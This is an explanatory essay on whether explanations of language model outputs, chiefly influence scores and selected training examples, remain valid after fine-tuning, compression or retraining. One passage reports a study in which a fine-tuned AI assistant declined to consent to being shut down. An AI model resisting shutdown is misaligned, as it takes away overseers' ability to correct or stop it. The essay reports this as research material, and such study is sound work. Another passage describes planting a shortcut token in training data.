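# Do explanations of a language model's outputs survive changes to the model, and how can that be tested?

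## What does it mean for an explanation of one output to survive a change to the model?

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text. Developers build one by adjusting a very large set of numbers until the program predicts its training text well. Nobody writes down the rules the finished model uses to answer a question, so researchers have developed methods for explaining its behaviour after the fact. In *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018) distinguish global interpretability, where a person can follow the whole logic of a model, from local interpretability, where a person can understand only the reasons for a specific decision. A local explanation is an account of why a model gave one output for one input.

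Developers usually retrain, specialise, compress or replace a model after someone has explained it, and an explanation that was true of the old model may be false of the new one.

Suppose a property company uses a language model to answer questions about its leases. An employee pastes in a clause and asks whether the tenant may sublet the flat without the landlord's consent. The model answers "No", and the system shows five training documents as the reason. A month later, the company trains the model further on several thousand newer leases. The answer and the five documents are still on file, and the employee wants to know whether this record still explains anything.

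### Parameters, checkpoints and updates

A model's parameters are the numbers that developers adjust. A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The likelihood of an output is the probability the model gives it. If the lease model gives "No" a probability of 0.8, the likelihood of that answer is 0.8. For a longer answer, researchers multiply the probabilities of its successive tokens and usually take the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum.

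Training reduces a measure of error called the loss. For language models, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the likelihood, which is about 0.22 for a text with likelihood 0.8 and about 0.69 for one with likelihood 0.5. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter rises. A training step moves all the parameters slightly against the gradient to lower the loss. Gradients also link a training document to an answer. If a step that lowers the loss on an old lease also lowers the loss on "No", the old lease supports that answer. Many methods of training data attribution, which estimate how much each training example contributed to an output, use this link to give each example an influence score.

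Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing model on a smaller, more specialised dataset. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common version that takes little compute, trains only small added layers and leaves the original parameters unchanged. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) writes the result as θ + Δ, where θ is the base model's parameters and Δ is what the added layers contribute. A checkpoint is a copy of the parameters saved at one moment, so the employee's question concerns two checkpoints, one from before fine-tuning and one from after.

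Fine-tuning is only one kind of model update. The others differ in how much of the old model they keep:

- Another training seed. The developer repeats the training with the same data and method, but with different random choices, such as the starting values or the order of the examples. Researchers study the resulting disagreement between models under the name "churn".
- More training on the same kind of data, which carries the old parameters forward.
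- Fine-tuning on new data, as in the lease example.
- Compression. Quantization stores the parameters with fewer bits each, for instance as 8-bit integers in place of 32-bit numbers. Pruning sets some of them to zero.
- A new base model. Echterhoff and colleagues examined replacements such as Llama 1 by Llama 2, where the developer must train the added layers again from the start, because the old ones belong to the old model.

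### Four kinds of local explanation

The five leases are an example-based explanation, which is a small set of training examples said to support the output. The set has to be small because nobody can read thousands of documents. Schoenegger and Roth studied selections of 1, 5, 10 and 25 examples out of about 86,600 in *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* (2026).

A feature attribution gives each part of the input, usually each word, a score for its effect on the output. In an example from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), a model predicts that a patient has the flu; "sneeze" and "headache" count in favour, and "no fatigue" counts against. The paper's method, LIME, makes many copies of the input with some words removed and records the model's prediction for each. It then fits a weighted sum to those predictions, counting copies more heavily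 the closer they are to the original. The weights in the sum are the word scores. For the lease, we hope to see high scores on "prior written consent".

The model can also explain its own output, either in a justification written with the answer or in step-by-step reasoning before it. These explanations are hard to judge partly because they read well. Sun (2026) notes in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that a coherent reasoning trace may still be an after-the-fact rationalisation of the answer.

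A counterfactual explanation is a changed input for which the model would have decided differently. Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, require the change to be minimal. If deleting "not" from the clause changes the answer to "Yes", the edited clause shows that the decision depended on that word.

All four kinds of explanation can be convincing and wrong. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. Five leases about subletting are a very plausible reason for an answer about subletting, but a reader cannot tell by looking at them whether they helped produce the "No".

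### Three senses of "survive"

The simplest sense of survival is output persistence, meaning that the updated model still answers "No". An update can end persistence by correcting a mistake or by introducing one, so overall accuracy is a poor guide to it. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, found that compressed models with nearly unchanged accuracy had switched many individual answers, with similar numbers going from right to wrong and from wrong to right.

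How often outputs persist depends on the size of the change and on how far the old model's most probable token led the next one. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) compared 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 open models with their originals and measured how often the most probable token changed. That rate closely followed the total variation between the two models' predictions, which is half the summed absolute difference between their probabilities. At two bits per parameter, nearly every decision changed. An update changes a single decision when it reduces the gap between the log-probabilities of the two leading tokens by more than the original gap. If "No" had a probability of 0.8 and "Yes" 0.2, the gap was about 1.39. At 0.52 and 0.48 it was only 0.08, so a small change could reverse the answer.

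An explanation survives in the second sense, validity after the change, if the old explanation, left exactly as it was, passes the same test on the new model that it passed on the old one. The test depends on the kind of explanation. To test the five leases, one can train the model on them for one step and check whether "No" becomes more likely than after a step on five random documents, as Schoenegger and Roth did for their selections. To test word scores, one can delete the top words and check whether the probability of "No" falls. To test a counterfactual, one can give the new model the edited clause. A written account is harder to retest because, as Sun points out, free text cannot be cut out of the input the way a highlighted word can.

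Survival can also mean stability, meaning that a new explanation computed on the updated model resembles the old one. If the attribution method now picks five leases and three of them were in the original five, the overlap is 60 per cent. For word scores, researchers often measure the resemblance with a rank correlation.

These senses are easy to confuse, but an explanation can survive in one and not in another. Suppose the training data contain forty nearly identical subletting clauses. Fine-tuning shifts all the influence scores slightly, and the top five are replaced by another five of the forty. Stability is then zero, even though the original five may still support "No" as well as before. Conversely, Schoenegger and Roth include a baseline, BM25, that ranks training documents by the words they share with the question and answer. It returns the same documents for the same question and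 answer regardless of the model, so its stability is perfect but provides no evidence about the model.

An explanation can even stay valid after the model stops giving the output it explains. Suppose the fine-tuned lease model now answers "Yes" with probability 0.6. A training step on the old five leases might still raise the probability of "No" from 0.40 to 0.43, more than a step on a random set would. The leases would then pass their test even though the model no longer answers "No".

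### Same or different output, same or different explanation

Combining the first sense with the third gives four possible results. Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020) used a version of this scheme for image classifiers in *How Good is your Explanation?* They trained several classifiers, each on data with a different portion left out, and compared the explanations for the same image. They wanted the explanations to be close when both classifiers in a pair were right and far apart when only one was. For an open-ended text model, it makes more sense to sort the cases by whether the output is the same, since one may want to explain wrong answers too.

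People hope that if an update leaves an output unchanged, the explanation will stay the same too. That result is consistent with the view that the update did not change the model's reasons. But BM25, which ranks texts by word overlap without using the model, would also give the same explanation for the same output. The result is therefore weak evidence until we know that the explanation method depends on the model at all.

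A result is hardest to interpret when the output stays the same but the explanation changes. The changed model may reach the same output by a different process, the explanation method may be noisy, or several explanations may have been equally good before the change. Jacovi and Goldberg report that much of the literature assumes that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Under this assumption, a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models with the same predictions, but the assumption doesn't apply to models known to agree on only one output.

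A model's reasons can change while its answers stay the same. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94 per cent accuracy on held-out posts, partly by relying on header words such as "Posting". With the headers removed, the classifier relied on the names of prolific posters instead. A post could keep its label through that change even though the original explanation no longer applied. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, planted a giveaway token in most of the training examples of small text classifiers and tracked the word scores through fine-tuning. The classifiers came to rely on the planted token while their accuracy on clean text remained competitive. The study is small, and similar accuracy does not prove that each answer stayed the same, but it shows why one should not infer unchanged reasons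 from unchanged performance.

When an update changes a model's output, one would expect a faithful method to give a different explanation, but the new explanation alone does not show what the update did. Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, fine-tuned a small model on bad medical advice, after which it recommended urgent care less often. For one prompt, "headache" had the highest word score in the new model. Only a comparison with the old model showed that the score for "mild" had risen the most.

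The remaining case is a different output with the same explanation. Fel and colleagues treat this as a contradiction, since one explanation cannot account for two opposite outcomes. If the system shows the same five leases as support for "No" in March and for "Yes" in April, it is probably wrong at least once. But a list of documents that affected the output, without saying whether each counted for or against it, could be accurate both times.

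### Why a good explanation should sometimes change

A faithful explanation has to follow the model, so when the model's reasons change, the explanation should change with them. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, make the point with the function f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The gradient of the output with respect to the inputs is the pair of weights (w₁, w₂), and that pair serves as the explanation. Put in some numbers. With weights (3, 1) and input (1, 2), the output is 3 + 2 = 5. Now let an update change the weights to (1, 2). The output is 1 + 4 = 5, exactly as before, while the explanation has gone from (3, 1) to (1, 2). Nothing has gone wrong with the explanation: the first input used to contribute most of the total, and now the second does. (Two such functions that agreed on every input would need identical weights. Agreement on one input guarantees nothing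 of the kind.)

Adebayo and colleagues turned this into a test for image classifiers. They replaced a trained network's parameters with random ones, layer by layer, and checked whether its saliency maps, which are feature attributions drawn over a picture, changed. Plain gradient maps did, but maps from a method named Guided Backpropagation hardly changed, even though the network had lost everything it had learned. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that Guided Backpropagation passes a modified version of the test, designed to control for confounding factors in the original tasks, so whether the method fails is open to dispute. The paper keeps the principle that nobody should explain a model with a method that is independent of the model.

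### The premise of staying close to the prediction

Schoenegger and Roth state as a premise that a local explanation is meaningful only as long as the model has not changed so much that it departs from the original prediction. They cite Ribeiro and colleagues and Guidotti and colleagues for this, but neither group quite makes that claim in the cited work.

Ribeiro and colleagues require an explanation to be "locally faithful", meaning that it must match the model's behaviour in the vicinity of the instance. Their vicinity consists of similar inputs. LIME chooses its simple function g to keep the following sum small:

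Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

Here z runs over altered copies of the input, π(z) is larger for copies closer to the original, and f is the model, which stays fixed while the inputs vary. Guidotti and colleagues define a local explanation as the output of a function of the black box, a simpler local predictor that imitates it, and the record to explain. A different black box therefore poses a new explanation problem, and the definition does not guarantee that the old explanation still applies, however similar the two models are.

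So the premise sensibly extends an idea about neighbouring inputs to neighbouring models. It rules out citing the five leases as the reason for the lease model's answer after that answer has switched to "Yes". But the condition it sets is necessary, not sufficient. The two-weight function kept exactly the same prediction while its reasons changed places, and the lease model could do the same. The premise also doesn't establish that the leases supported "No" in the first place. Schoenegger and Roth themselves warn that a selected set may support a different decision.

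## Which altered model does an influence score describe?

Schoenegger and Roth assume that a local explanation applies only to models that stay close to the original prediction. The mathematics behind many influence scores imposes a similar limit. The best-known method is the influence function, which estimates how a model would change if one training example counted for slightly less. Statisticians developed it in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang brought it to deep learning in 2017.

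Influence scores correctly predict the effect of leave-one-out retraining for some simple models, but mostly not for neural networks. In leave-one-out retraining, a developer trains the model again without one example and measures what changes. People usually read influence scores as predictions of this change, so they take a high score for an old lease to mean that a lease model trained without it would be less confident in "No".

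### The formula, step by step

Let J(θ) be the average loss of a model with parameters θ over N training examples, and suppose that training has reached the parameters θ* where J is lowest. To reduce the weight of one example z, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, subtract a small multiple of its loss:

Q(θ, ε) = J(θ) − ε · L(z, θ)

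This is the ordinary training objective when ε = 0. When ε = 1/N, z's term in the average cancels, leaving the objective for training without z, up to a constant factor.

The next step is to follow the optimum. Write r(ε) for the parameters that minimise Q at a given ε, so that r(0) = θ*. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so for every small ε

∇J(r(ε)) − ε · ∇L(z, r(ε)) = 0

Differentiating with respect to ε, and then setting ε to 0, gives

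H · r′(0) − ∇L(z, θ*) = 0, and therefore r′(0) = H⁻¹ · ∇L(z, θ*)

H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of J. It measures curvature, or how fast the gradient changes as the parameters move. The formula divides by H because the same push shifts the optimum less where the curvature is high.

The path r(ε) is generally a curve. The influence function replaces it with its tangent at ε = 0, which is the first-order term, and extends the tangent to ε = 1/N:

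parameters without z ≈ θ* + (1/N) · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z, θ*)

By the chain rule, multiplying this shift by the gradient of the loss on the output gives the score:

change in the output's loss ≈ (1/N) · ∇L(output, θ*)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z, θ*)

A positive score means removing z would make the output less likely, so z supported it. Some papers instead define the score for adding weight to z, which reverses the sign.

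Every factor in the score except 1/N depends on the model's current parameters. A model update can therefore change the output's gradient, the curvature and the training example's gradient, so a score applies to one checkpoint. The same is true of methods that need less computation. GradSim, one of three methods compared in *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026), leaves out the curvature and scores an example by how similar its gradient is to the output's, but both gradients still come from a particular checkpoint.

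### A model with one parameter

Suppose a model has a single parameter θ and always predicts θ. Its loss on a number y is ½(θ − y)², so the gradient is θ − y and the curvature is 1. The training set is ten numbers with a mean of 3, so training ends at θ* = 3. One of the ten is a 6, and we want to know how much it helps the model on a test value of 5.

The gradient for the test value is 3 − 5 = −2, and the gradient for the training example is 3 − 6 = −3. The score is (1/10) × (−2) × (−3) = 0.6, so the formula predicts that removing the 6 would raise the loss on the 5 by 0.6. If we remove it, the mean of the other nine numbers is 2.67 and the loss rises from 2 to 2.72. The true effect is 0.72, so the estimate has the right sign but is about a sixth too small.

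If an update moves the parameter to 4, the same calculation gives (1/10) × (−1) × (−2) = 0.2. At 5.5 it gives −0.025. This score is negative because the model's prediction is already too high for the test value of 5, and training on the 6 would pull it higher. The training example and the test value are the same throughout, so the scores differ only because the checkpoint does.

### Five gaps between the score and retraining

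Bae and colleagues broke the difference between influence estimates and leave-one-out retraining into five parts. For logistic regression, a simple classifier whose regularised loss has a single minimum, all five parts were zero when rounded to three decimal places. Neural networks violate several of the assumptions used to derive influence estimates.

The warm-start gap arises because the formula follows the optimum from the trained parameters, whereas a developer who retrains from scratch starts from untrained ones. A large network can fit its training data about equally well with many different sets of parameters, so the two methods can arrive at different ones. Bae and colleagues reused the original starting values and, for the length of the original training, the same order of batches, so a new random seed cannot explain the gap they found.

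The proximity gap comes from damping, a small positive number λ that practitioners add to the curvature in every direction. They add it because a neural network's loss is often flat or curves downward in some directions, which leaves H without a usable inverse. Damping has the same effect as a penalty for moving away from the trained parameters. In the one-parameter model, a λ of 0.5 would shrink the predicted shift from 0.3 to 0.2.

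Developers also tend to stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, which produces the non-convergence gap. Suppose the one-parameter model stopped early, at θ = 2, where its loss on the 5 is 4.5. Someone removes the 6 and resumes training. The parameter rises to 2.67 and the loss falls to 2.72, which makes the 6 look harmful. But if training had resumed with the 6 still in the data, the parameter would have reached 3 and the loss would have fallen further, to 2. Most of the change came from the extra training. Bae and colleagues regard the effect of that extra training as a nuisance and say influence functions are arguably more useful than retraining here.

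Linearization error comes from using the tangent in place of the curve, which is why the worked example gave 0.6 when the true effect was 0.72. Solver error arises because the full H of a large network is too big to store and invert, so software approximates the result.

To measure the five parts, Bae and colleagues removed one randomly chosen example at a time, 20 times for each model, and compared the networks' outputs on the training set. The model they tested that was most like a modern language model was a two-layer transformer (the usual type of network for language models) trained on the Penn Treebank, a standard text collection. Its average distances were 57.9 for the warm start, 30.8 for proximity, 61.7 for non-convergence, 5.0 for linearization and 3.3 for the solver. The disagreement therefore came mostly from the first three parts rather than from inaccurate arithmetic. Linearization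 and solver errors were larger in this transformer than in any other model they tested, though, and were close to zero in the image classifiers.

### The proximal Bregman response function

If the score does not describe a retrained model, what does it describe? Bae and colleagues wrote down an objective for which the warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps disappear. They call its solution the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. With θˢ for the parameters at which training actually stopped, the PBRF is the θ that minimises

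(1/N) · Σ D(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θˢ, xᵢ)) − ε · L(z, θ) + (λ/2) · ‖θ − θˢ‖²

The first term holds the predictions in place. Here f(θ, xᵢ) is the prediction for training input xᵢ, and D is the Bregman divergence, a measure of how far a new prediction has moved from the old one:

D(y, yˢ) = L(y) − L(yˢ) − ∇L(yˢ)ᵀ · (y − yˢ)

The divergence is zero when the predictions agree, and it cannot be negative for the usual loss functions. For those losses, minimising this term amounts to training the network on its own earlier predictions instead of the true answers. Fitting the rest of the data better does not reduce the term, so the effect of further training is excluded.

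The second term reduces the weight of example z, as in the derivation above, so doing worse on z improves the objective. The third term is the damping penalty, which keeps the parameters themselves near θˢ.

When ε is zero, θˢ minimises the whole expression, so the formula has a proper starting point no matter how early training stopped. For the one-parameter model that stopped at 2, with squared loss and λ set to zero, D is ½(θ − 2)². The PBRF is then 1.56, and the influence formula gives 1.6. Resuming training without the 6 gives 2.67, which is on the other side of 2.

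For the lease model, the PBRF describes what happens to "No" if one old lease is given less weight while the model still predicts its other training texts much as before. This is the closest mathematical match to Schoenegger and Roth's premise, but their premise concerns one output, while the PBRF limits changes in predictions across the whole training set.

In practice, researchers also replace H with the Gauss–Newton matrix, a version of the curvature that is never negative. Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026) explain in *Steering by Influence* that dividing by this matrix gives less weight to parameter changes that would strongly alter predictions on the reference data. An example therefore scores highly if it affects the chosen output without changing other predictions much.

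Bae and colleagues then tested how well influence estimates matched each altered model. They trained five networks on a tenth of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and measured the Pearson correlation between the estimated and actual changes in test loss, where 1 means a perfect positive linear relationship.

| Network | Retrained from scratch (Pearson) | Retrained from trained parameters (Pearson) | PBRF (Pearson) | PBRF (rank correlation) |
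|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

The correlations with the PBRF range from 0.81 to 0.99, and those with retraining from scratch range from −0.55 to 0.45. The last column also matters, because anyone who picks the top five examples relies on their order. For LeNet, the order agreed only moderately, even with the PBRF.

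Bae and colleagues ran a further check that supports the account of non-convergence. They resumed training twice, once with all the data and once without the example, and took the difference. Compared with ordinary resumed training, this raised the Pearson correlation with influence estimates from 0.21 to 0.73 on MNIST and from 0.05 to 0.69 on Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures.

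### Are influence functions fragile?

The PBRF was a reply to *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020), which compared influence scores with retraining in networks of increasing size. In the first network, which was small enough to compute H exactly, the rank correlation was 0.97 with weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) and 0.51 without it. Widening the network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. On MNIST, for the test image with the highest loss, the Pearson correlation was 0.95 in a network with 2,600 parameters and 0.24 in the much deeper ResNet-50. On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, the correlations were below 0.15.

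Basu and colleagues concluded that influence estimates in deep networks are fragile and often wrong. Bae and colleagues replied that the estimates are "accurate answers to a different question".

The details of the earlier experiments partly support the reply. Basu and colleagues usually resumed from the trained parameters instead of retraining from scratch. In their MNIST and CIFAR-10 tests they ran only about 6 per cent of the original steps, so unfinished training could distort the comparison. They saw this happen on ImageNet, where training for two more epochs (passes through the data) with every image included lowered the loss on one of their two test images by 0.679. They noted that such changes could overpower the effect of leaving out one image.

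Some of the findings still conflict. Basu and colleagues blamed network depth, but Bae and colleagues found no strong relationship between depth and the size of the gaps. Basu and colleagues also reported that retraining from scratch and resuming from the trained parameters gave similar results, but the warm-start gap was among the largest that Bae and colleagues measured. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) later re-examined the experiments and the procedures researchers use to validate influence functions.

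However, the two sides agree on the main point, that influence scores predict the results of leave-one-out retraining poorly in deep networks. I think Bae and colleagues successfully defend the calculation, but not the way most people interpret it. An accurate estimate of the PBRF doesn't help someone who wants to know whether the lease model would still output "No" after retraining.

### What later work confirmed

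Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, scaled the method to language models with up to 52 billion parameters using EK-FAC, an approximation of the curvature that requires less computation. They tested their estimates against the PBRF but did not test how well the PBRF captures the training effects people care about. Because the PBRF is so local, they expected it to miss large reorganisations inside a model.

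One example from Grosse and colleagues also shows how easily an explanation can be attached to the wrong checkpoint. A fine-tuned AI assistant declined to consent to being shut down, and they list the training passages with the most influence on that reply. However, they computed the influence scores on pretrained models, so the passages show what would affect the reply's likelihood in a pretrained model and leave out the contribution of fine-tuning. They say that studying pretraining and fine-tuning together is future work.

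The PBRF reading has since become common in language model research. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an interpretability survey, presents it as a way to avoid the original formula's unrealistic assumptions. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which uses influence functions to study grammar, treats a score as the trained model's response to extra weight on a sentence, rather than as a direct prediction of retraining without it.

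*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) is less favourable, reporting that influence functions perform consistently poorly in most of its settings. It gives uncertain convergence during fine-tuning as one reason, which fits the non-convergence gap. It also objects, more basically, that influence functions are defined by changes in parameters, which need not reflect changes in behaviour.

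Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether high-scoring examples are at least the right kind of example. They trained GPT-2-type models (small language models of a 2019 design) with and without the sentences that contain a given grammatical pattern. They kept the test cases that only the model trained with those sentences got right, because retraining had shown that the removed sentences mattered there. They then measured what share of the ten highest-ranked sentences came from the removed group. In their largest model, the best method reached 86 per cent for quantifiers after "there", as in "There are few cars", but only 30 per cent for reflexives such as "himself". For facts, the best result was 35 per cent. These rankings used the difference in influence between a correct sentence and an incorrect one, and a user explaining an ordinary answer may not have such a pair.

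So an influence score can indicate which kind of data is relevant even if it doesn't predict what happens when one example is removed. It is not always better at finding relevant data than BM25, the word-overlap baseline, which found the reflexive sentences every time.

### What later work revised

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) studies unrolled differentiation, which works out how the final parameters depend on an example's weight by differentiating through each training step. It proves that, over long enough training, the result approaches the influence function plus a part that lies in directions where the loss is flat. The proof allows the loss to have more than one lowest point, but it requires step sizes to shrink and training to converge to some local minimum. Developers rarely train language models long enough to converge.

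On this view, leave-one-out retraining is a valid but noisy test. Removing one example from a large dataset changes the average result only slightly, and variation between training runs hides the change. An influence score could therefore roughly predict the average result of many retrained models but fail to predict the result of any one of them. The experiments behind this view used small networks, and Bae and colleagues found poor agreement even when they held the starting values and batch order fixed, so noise between runs is probably not the whole explanation.

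The second change is practical, and more surprising. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, showed that a first-order score can forecast retraining almost perfectly if it describes the training run rather than only its end point. They fix the starting values and the data order, give each training example a weight wᵢ of 1, and treat the final loss on the test text as a function f of all the weights. The forecast for a different dataset is

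f(w) ≈ f(1) + Σ (∂f/∂wᵢ) · (wᵢ − 1)

Setting an example's weight to 0 removes that example. MAGIC finds the derivatives by working backwards through the training run, from the last step to the first, and adding up each example's contribution at every step. It doesn't need to invert H, and training doesn't need to have converged.

Ilyas and Engstrom tested this on Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, which they fine-tuned with LoRA. They repeatedly dropped a random 1 per cent of the fine-tuning data, retrained the model, and compared the predicted losses with the actual ones. The rank correlation was 0.97 for MAGIC, while the existing methods they tried, including EK-FAC, did no better than random guessing. MAGIC's accuracy falls as more data is dropped, and is lowest at 20 per cent, because the tangent becomes less accurate further from the original dataset.

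This forecast is for one particular run, repeated with the same random choices and slightly less data. Each test output requires its own backward pass, which takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) describes a way to make estimates for many outputs at once with less compute, tested on an image classifier and a language model with 92 million parameters.

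MAGIC can also fail over long training runs. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) tested it on small language models trained from scratch on web text and arithmetic. Over a full run of 30,518 steps in an 86-million-parameter model, the computed values grew until 44.7 per cent of the scores were no longer finite. Clipping the values made the scores finite, but their rank correlation with the results of retraining was 0.22 and 0.17 in two runs, close to chance. Over windows of 100 steps in a larger model, the correlation was between 0.86 and 0.99. Over a 400-step window in the smaller model it was −0.08, but the batch size also changed, so the window's length may not be the only cause.

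Lee and colleagues also tried the plain product of gradients at a single checkpoint. Its correlation with retraining was near zero, even over the short windows where MAGIC worked. This is a reason for caution about the single-checkpoint scores that take the least compute, but it doesn't rule out all single-checkpoint scores, because this baseline leaves out the curvature.

The 2022 finding should therefore be stated more narrowly than it often is. Data attribution can forecast the results of retraining, but the successful forecasts cover only a short stretch of training or a fine-tuning run, with the random choices fixed and little data removed. The standard influence function describes an even smaller change, in which one training example's weight shifts slightly and the model's predictions stay close to their original values.

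The lease company's update, by contrast, added several thousand new leases to the training data to change the model's predictions. Scores from the old checkpoint don't cover those leases, and the gradients and curvature used to compute the scores may have changed. If the fine-tuning barely changed the model, the old scores may still be a fair approximation, but the company would have to check that on the new checkpoint.

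## Can the selected examples support a different decision?

Even if the lease company had an accurate influence score for every training document, it could still choose the wrong five to show the employee. The five might include a document that makes "No" less likely, or odd documents that affect every answer the model gives, or they might all be copies of one clause.

So a selected set can support a different decision from the one it is meant to explain, but it is harder to say how often this happens. Schoenegger and Roth found that sets built from the highest influence scores match an output's gradient far worse than random sets do. Large gradients could produce much of that result even if no document favoured another answer, and the study did not score any other answer.

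### How a ranking becomes a set

The simplest way to choose documents is to sort them by influence score and take a few from one end of the list. Schoenegger and Roth call this naive selection and compare four versions: the most helpful documents, the most harmful, the most influential (largest absolute score) and the least influential (smallest absolute score).

Four old leases might have these scores for "No", where a positive score means support: A 0.9, B −1.4, C 0.5 and D 0.02. The two most helpful are A and C. The two most influential, by absolute value, are B and A, but B makes "No" less likely. If the system shows the employee B and A under the heading "reasons", one of the two is evidence against the answer.

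Schoenegger and Roth give helpful examples negative scores, while *RelatIF* (Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite, 2020) gives them positive ones. A developer who takes the scores from one program and the sorting rule from another could show the harmful documents by mistake.

An appendix by Schoenegger and Roth predicts what should happen when the examples selected by each rule are removed. Retraining without the most helpful examples should raise the loss on the output, and retraining without the most harmful ones should lower it. Removing the most influential examples should change the parameters most, and removing the least influential should change them least. These predictions come from the meaning of the scores, not from retraining.

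When a model has only two possible answers, evidence against one is evidence for the other. Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues (2024), in *AIDE*, prove the exact relation for two-label classifiers trained with the usual logistic loss. If p is the probability of "No", then

score for "No" = −((1 − p) / p) × score for "Yes"

At p = 0.8 the factor is a quarter, so a lease that scores −0.1 for "No" scores +0.4 for "Yes". But a language model can give many other answers, such as "It depends on the lease", so a document that counts against "No" doesn't necessarily count for "Yes".

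### Outliers and near-duplicates

Even a set of purely helpful examples can be a poor explanation. An influence score is a dot product, so it depends on the direction of the parameter change that a training example causes and grows with the size of that change. An unusual or mislabelled example tends to have a high loss and cause a large change, so it can score highly for many unrelated outputs.

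Barshan and colleagues measured this on a simple classifier of handwritten digits. They took the five most helpful training images for each of 10,000 test images, which could have given up to 50,000 different images. Ordinary influence scores gave only 4,984, and the classifier assigned those images' correct labels an average probability of 0.27. Their remedy is to divide each score by the size of the parameter change:

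relative influence of zᵢ = |score of zᵢ| / ‖H⁻¹gᵢ‖

Here gᵢ is the gradient of training example zᵢ, and H is the curvature of the training loss. The division leaves only the cosine of the angle between the parameter change and the test gradient, which measures how closely their directions agree. With this measure, the top-five lists contained 29,317 different images, with an average probability of 0.92.

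The outliers did affect the output, though. Barshan and colleagues retrained the classifier without the top example for each of 100 test images. Removing the ordinary choice raised the loss on the test image by 0.0106 on average, compared with 0.0084 for the relative choice. But it also changed the losses on the training set about eleven times as much as removing the relative choice did.

In their text example, a small network guessed the language of a surname and correctly labelled "Vasyukov" as Russian. The top training examples by ordinary influence included "Tokovoi", "Nasikan" and "Bakai", all Russian names that the network misclassified as Japanese. Training on them with their correct labels supports "Russian", but a reader who sees them beside the network's own labels might think they support "Japanese". The top examples by relative influence were "Gasyukov", "Tsayukov" and other names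 ending in "-kov".

The problem gets worse in language models when developers add up the gradient over all the tokens in a text. *Attribution-Based Compensation Is Incentive-Incompatible for LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work in which outlier texts with large gradients dominated the influence scores for this reason. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) distinguishes methods that use raw gradients, gradients rescaled to length one, and gradients adjusted to match Adam, a common training algorithm. LESS, one of the methods that Schoenegger and Roth tested, ranks examples by cosine. According to *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026), this is meant to keep long answers from dominating through the size of their gradients.

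Near-duplicates waste places in the set. If the top five leases all contain the same subletting clause, the employee learns little from the last four. Bhatt, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *DIVINE*, therefore choose the set S that maximises

I(S) + γ · R(S)

I(S) is the sum of the individual influence scores, R(S) is larger when the examples differ more from one another, and γ sets the balance between the two. On clothing pictures, the selected sets had 10 per cent less influence and 50 per cent more diversity. The program builds the set one example at a time, and a theorem guarantees that the result reaches at least 63 per cent of the best possible weighted sum of I(S) and R(S).

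That guarantee covers only the formula, not the set's real effect on the model. The sum I(S) treats the effects of separate examples as additive. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) identifies this assumption as a serious weakness of selecting the few highest-scoring examples, and notes that this method has no provable guarantee of finding the most influential set. Two nearly identical leases may each have a high score even though the second adds little once the model has learned from the first.

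Choosing varied examples does not guarantee that they support the model's decision either. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that their method would return a diverse set of outliers if the outliers were influential. In their study of 20 people with computing experience, participants rated a model's trustworthiness at 4.1 out of 5 after seeing a diverse set and at 2.6 after seeing the examples with the highest influence scores. These ratings measure how plausible people find the examples, not how faithful the examples are to the model. One participant said the diverse set "has more variety so it is more trustworthy", while another pointed out that a diverse set might contain conflicting items.

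AIDE, the method of Nematov and colleagues, deliberately shows conflicting examples but labels them, which matters because opposing evidence misleads only when it is presented as support. It sorts influential examples into four groups, according to whether they support or oppose the prediction and whether they have the predicted label or a different one. Within each group, it favours examples that are influential, similar to the input and different from one another. It shows only supporting examples if the user thinks the prediction is correct, and all four groups if the user thinks it is wrong. However, the grouping by label works only for classification, because an open-ended answer has no fixed list of labels.

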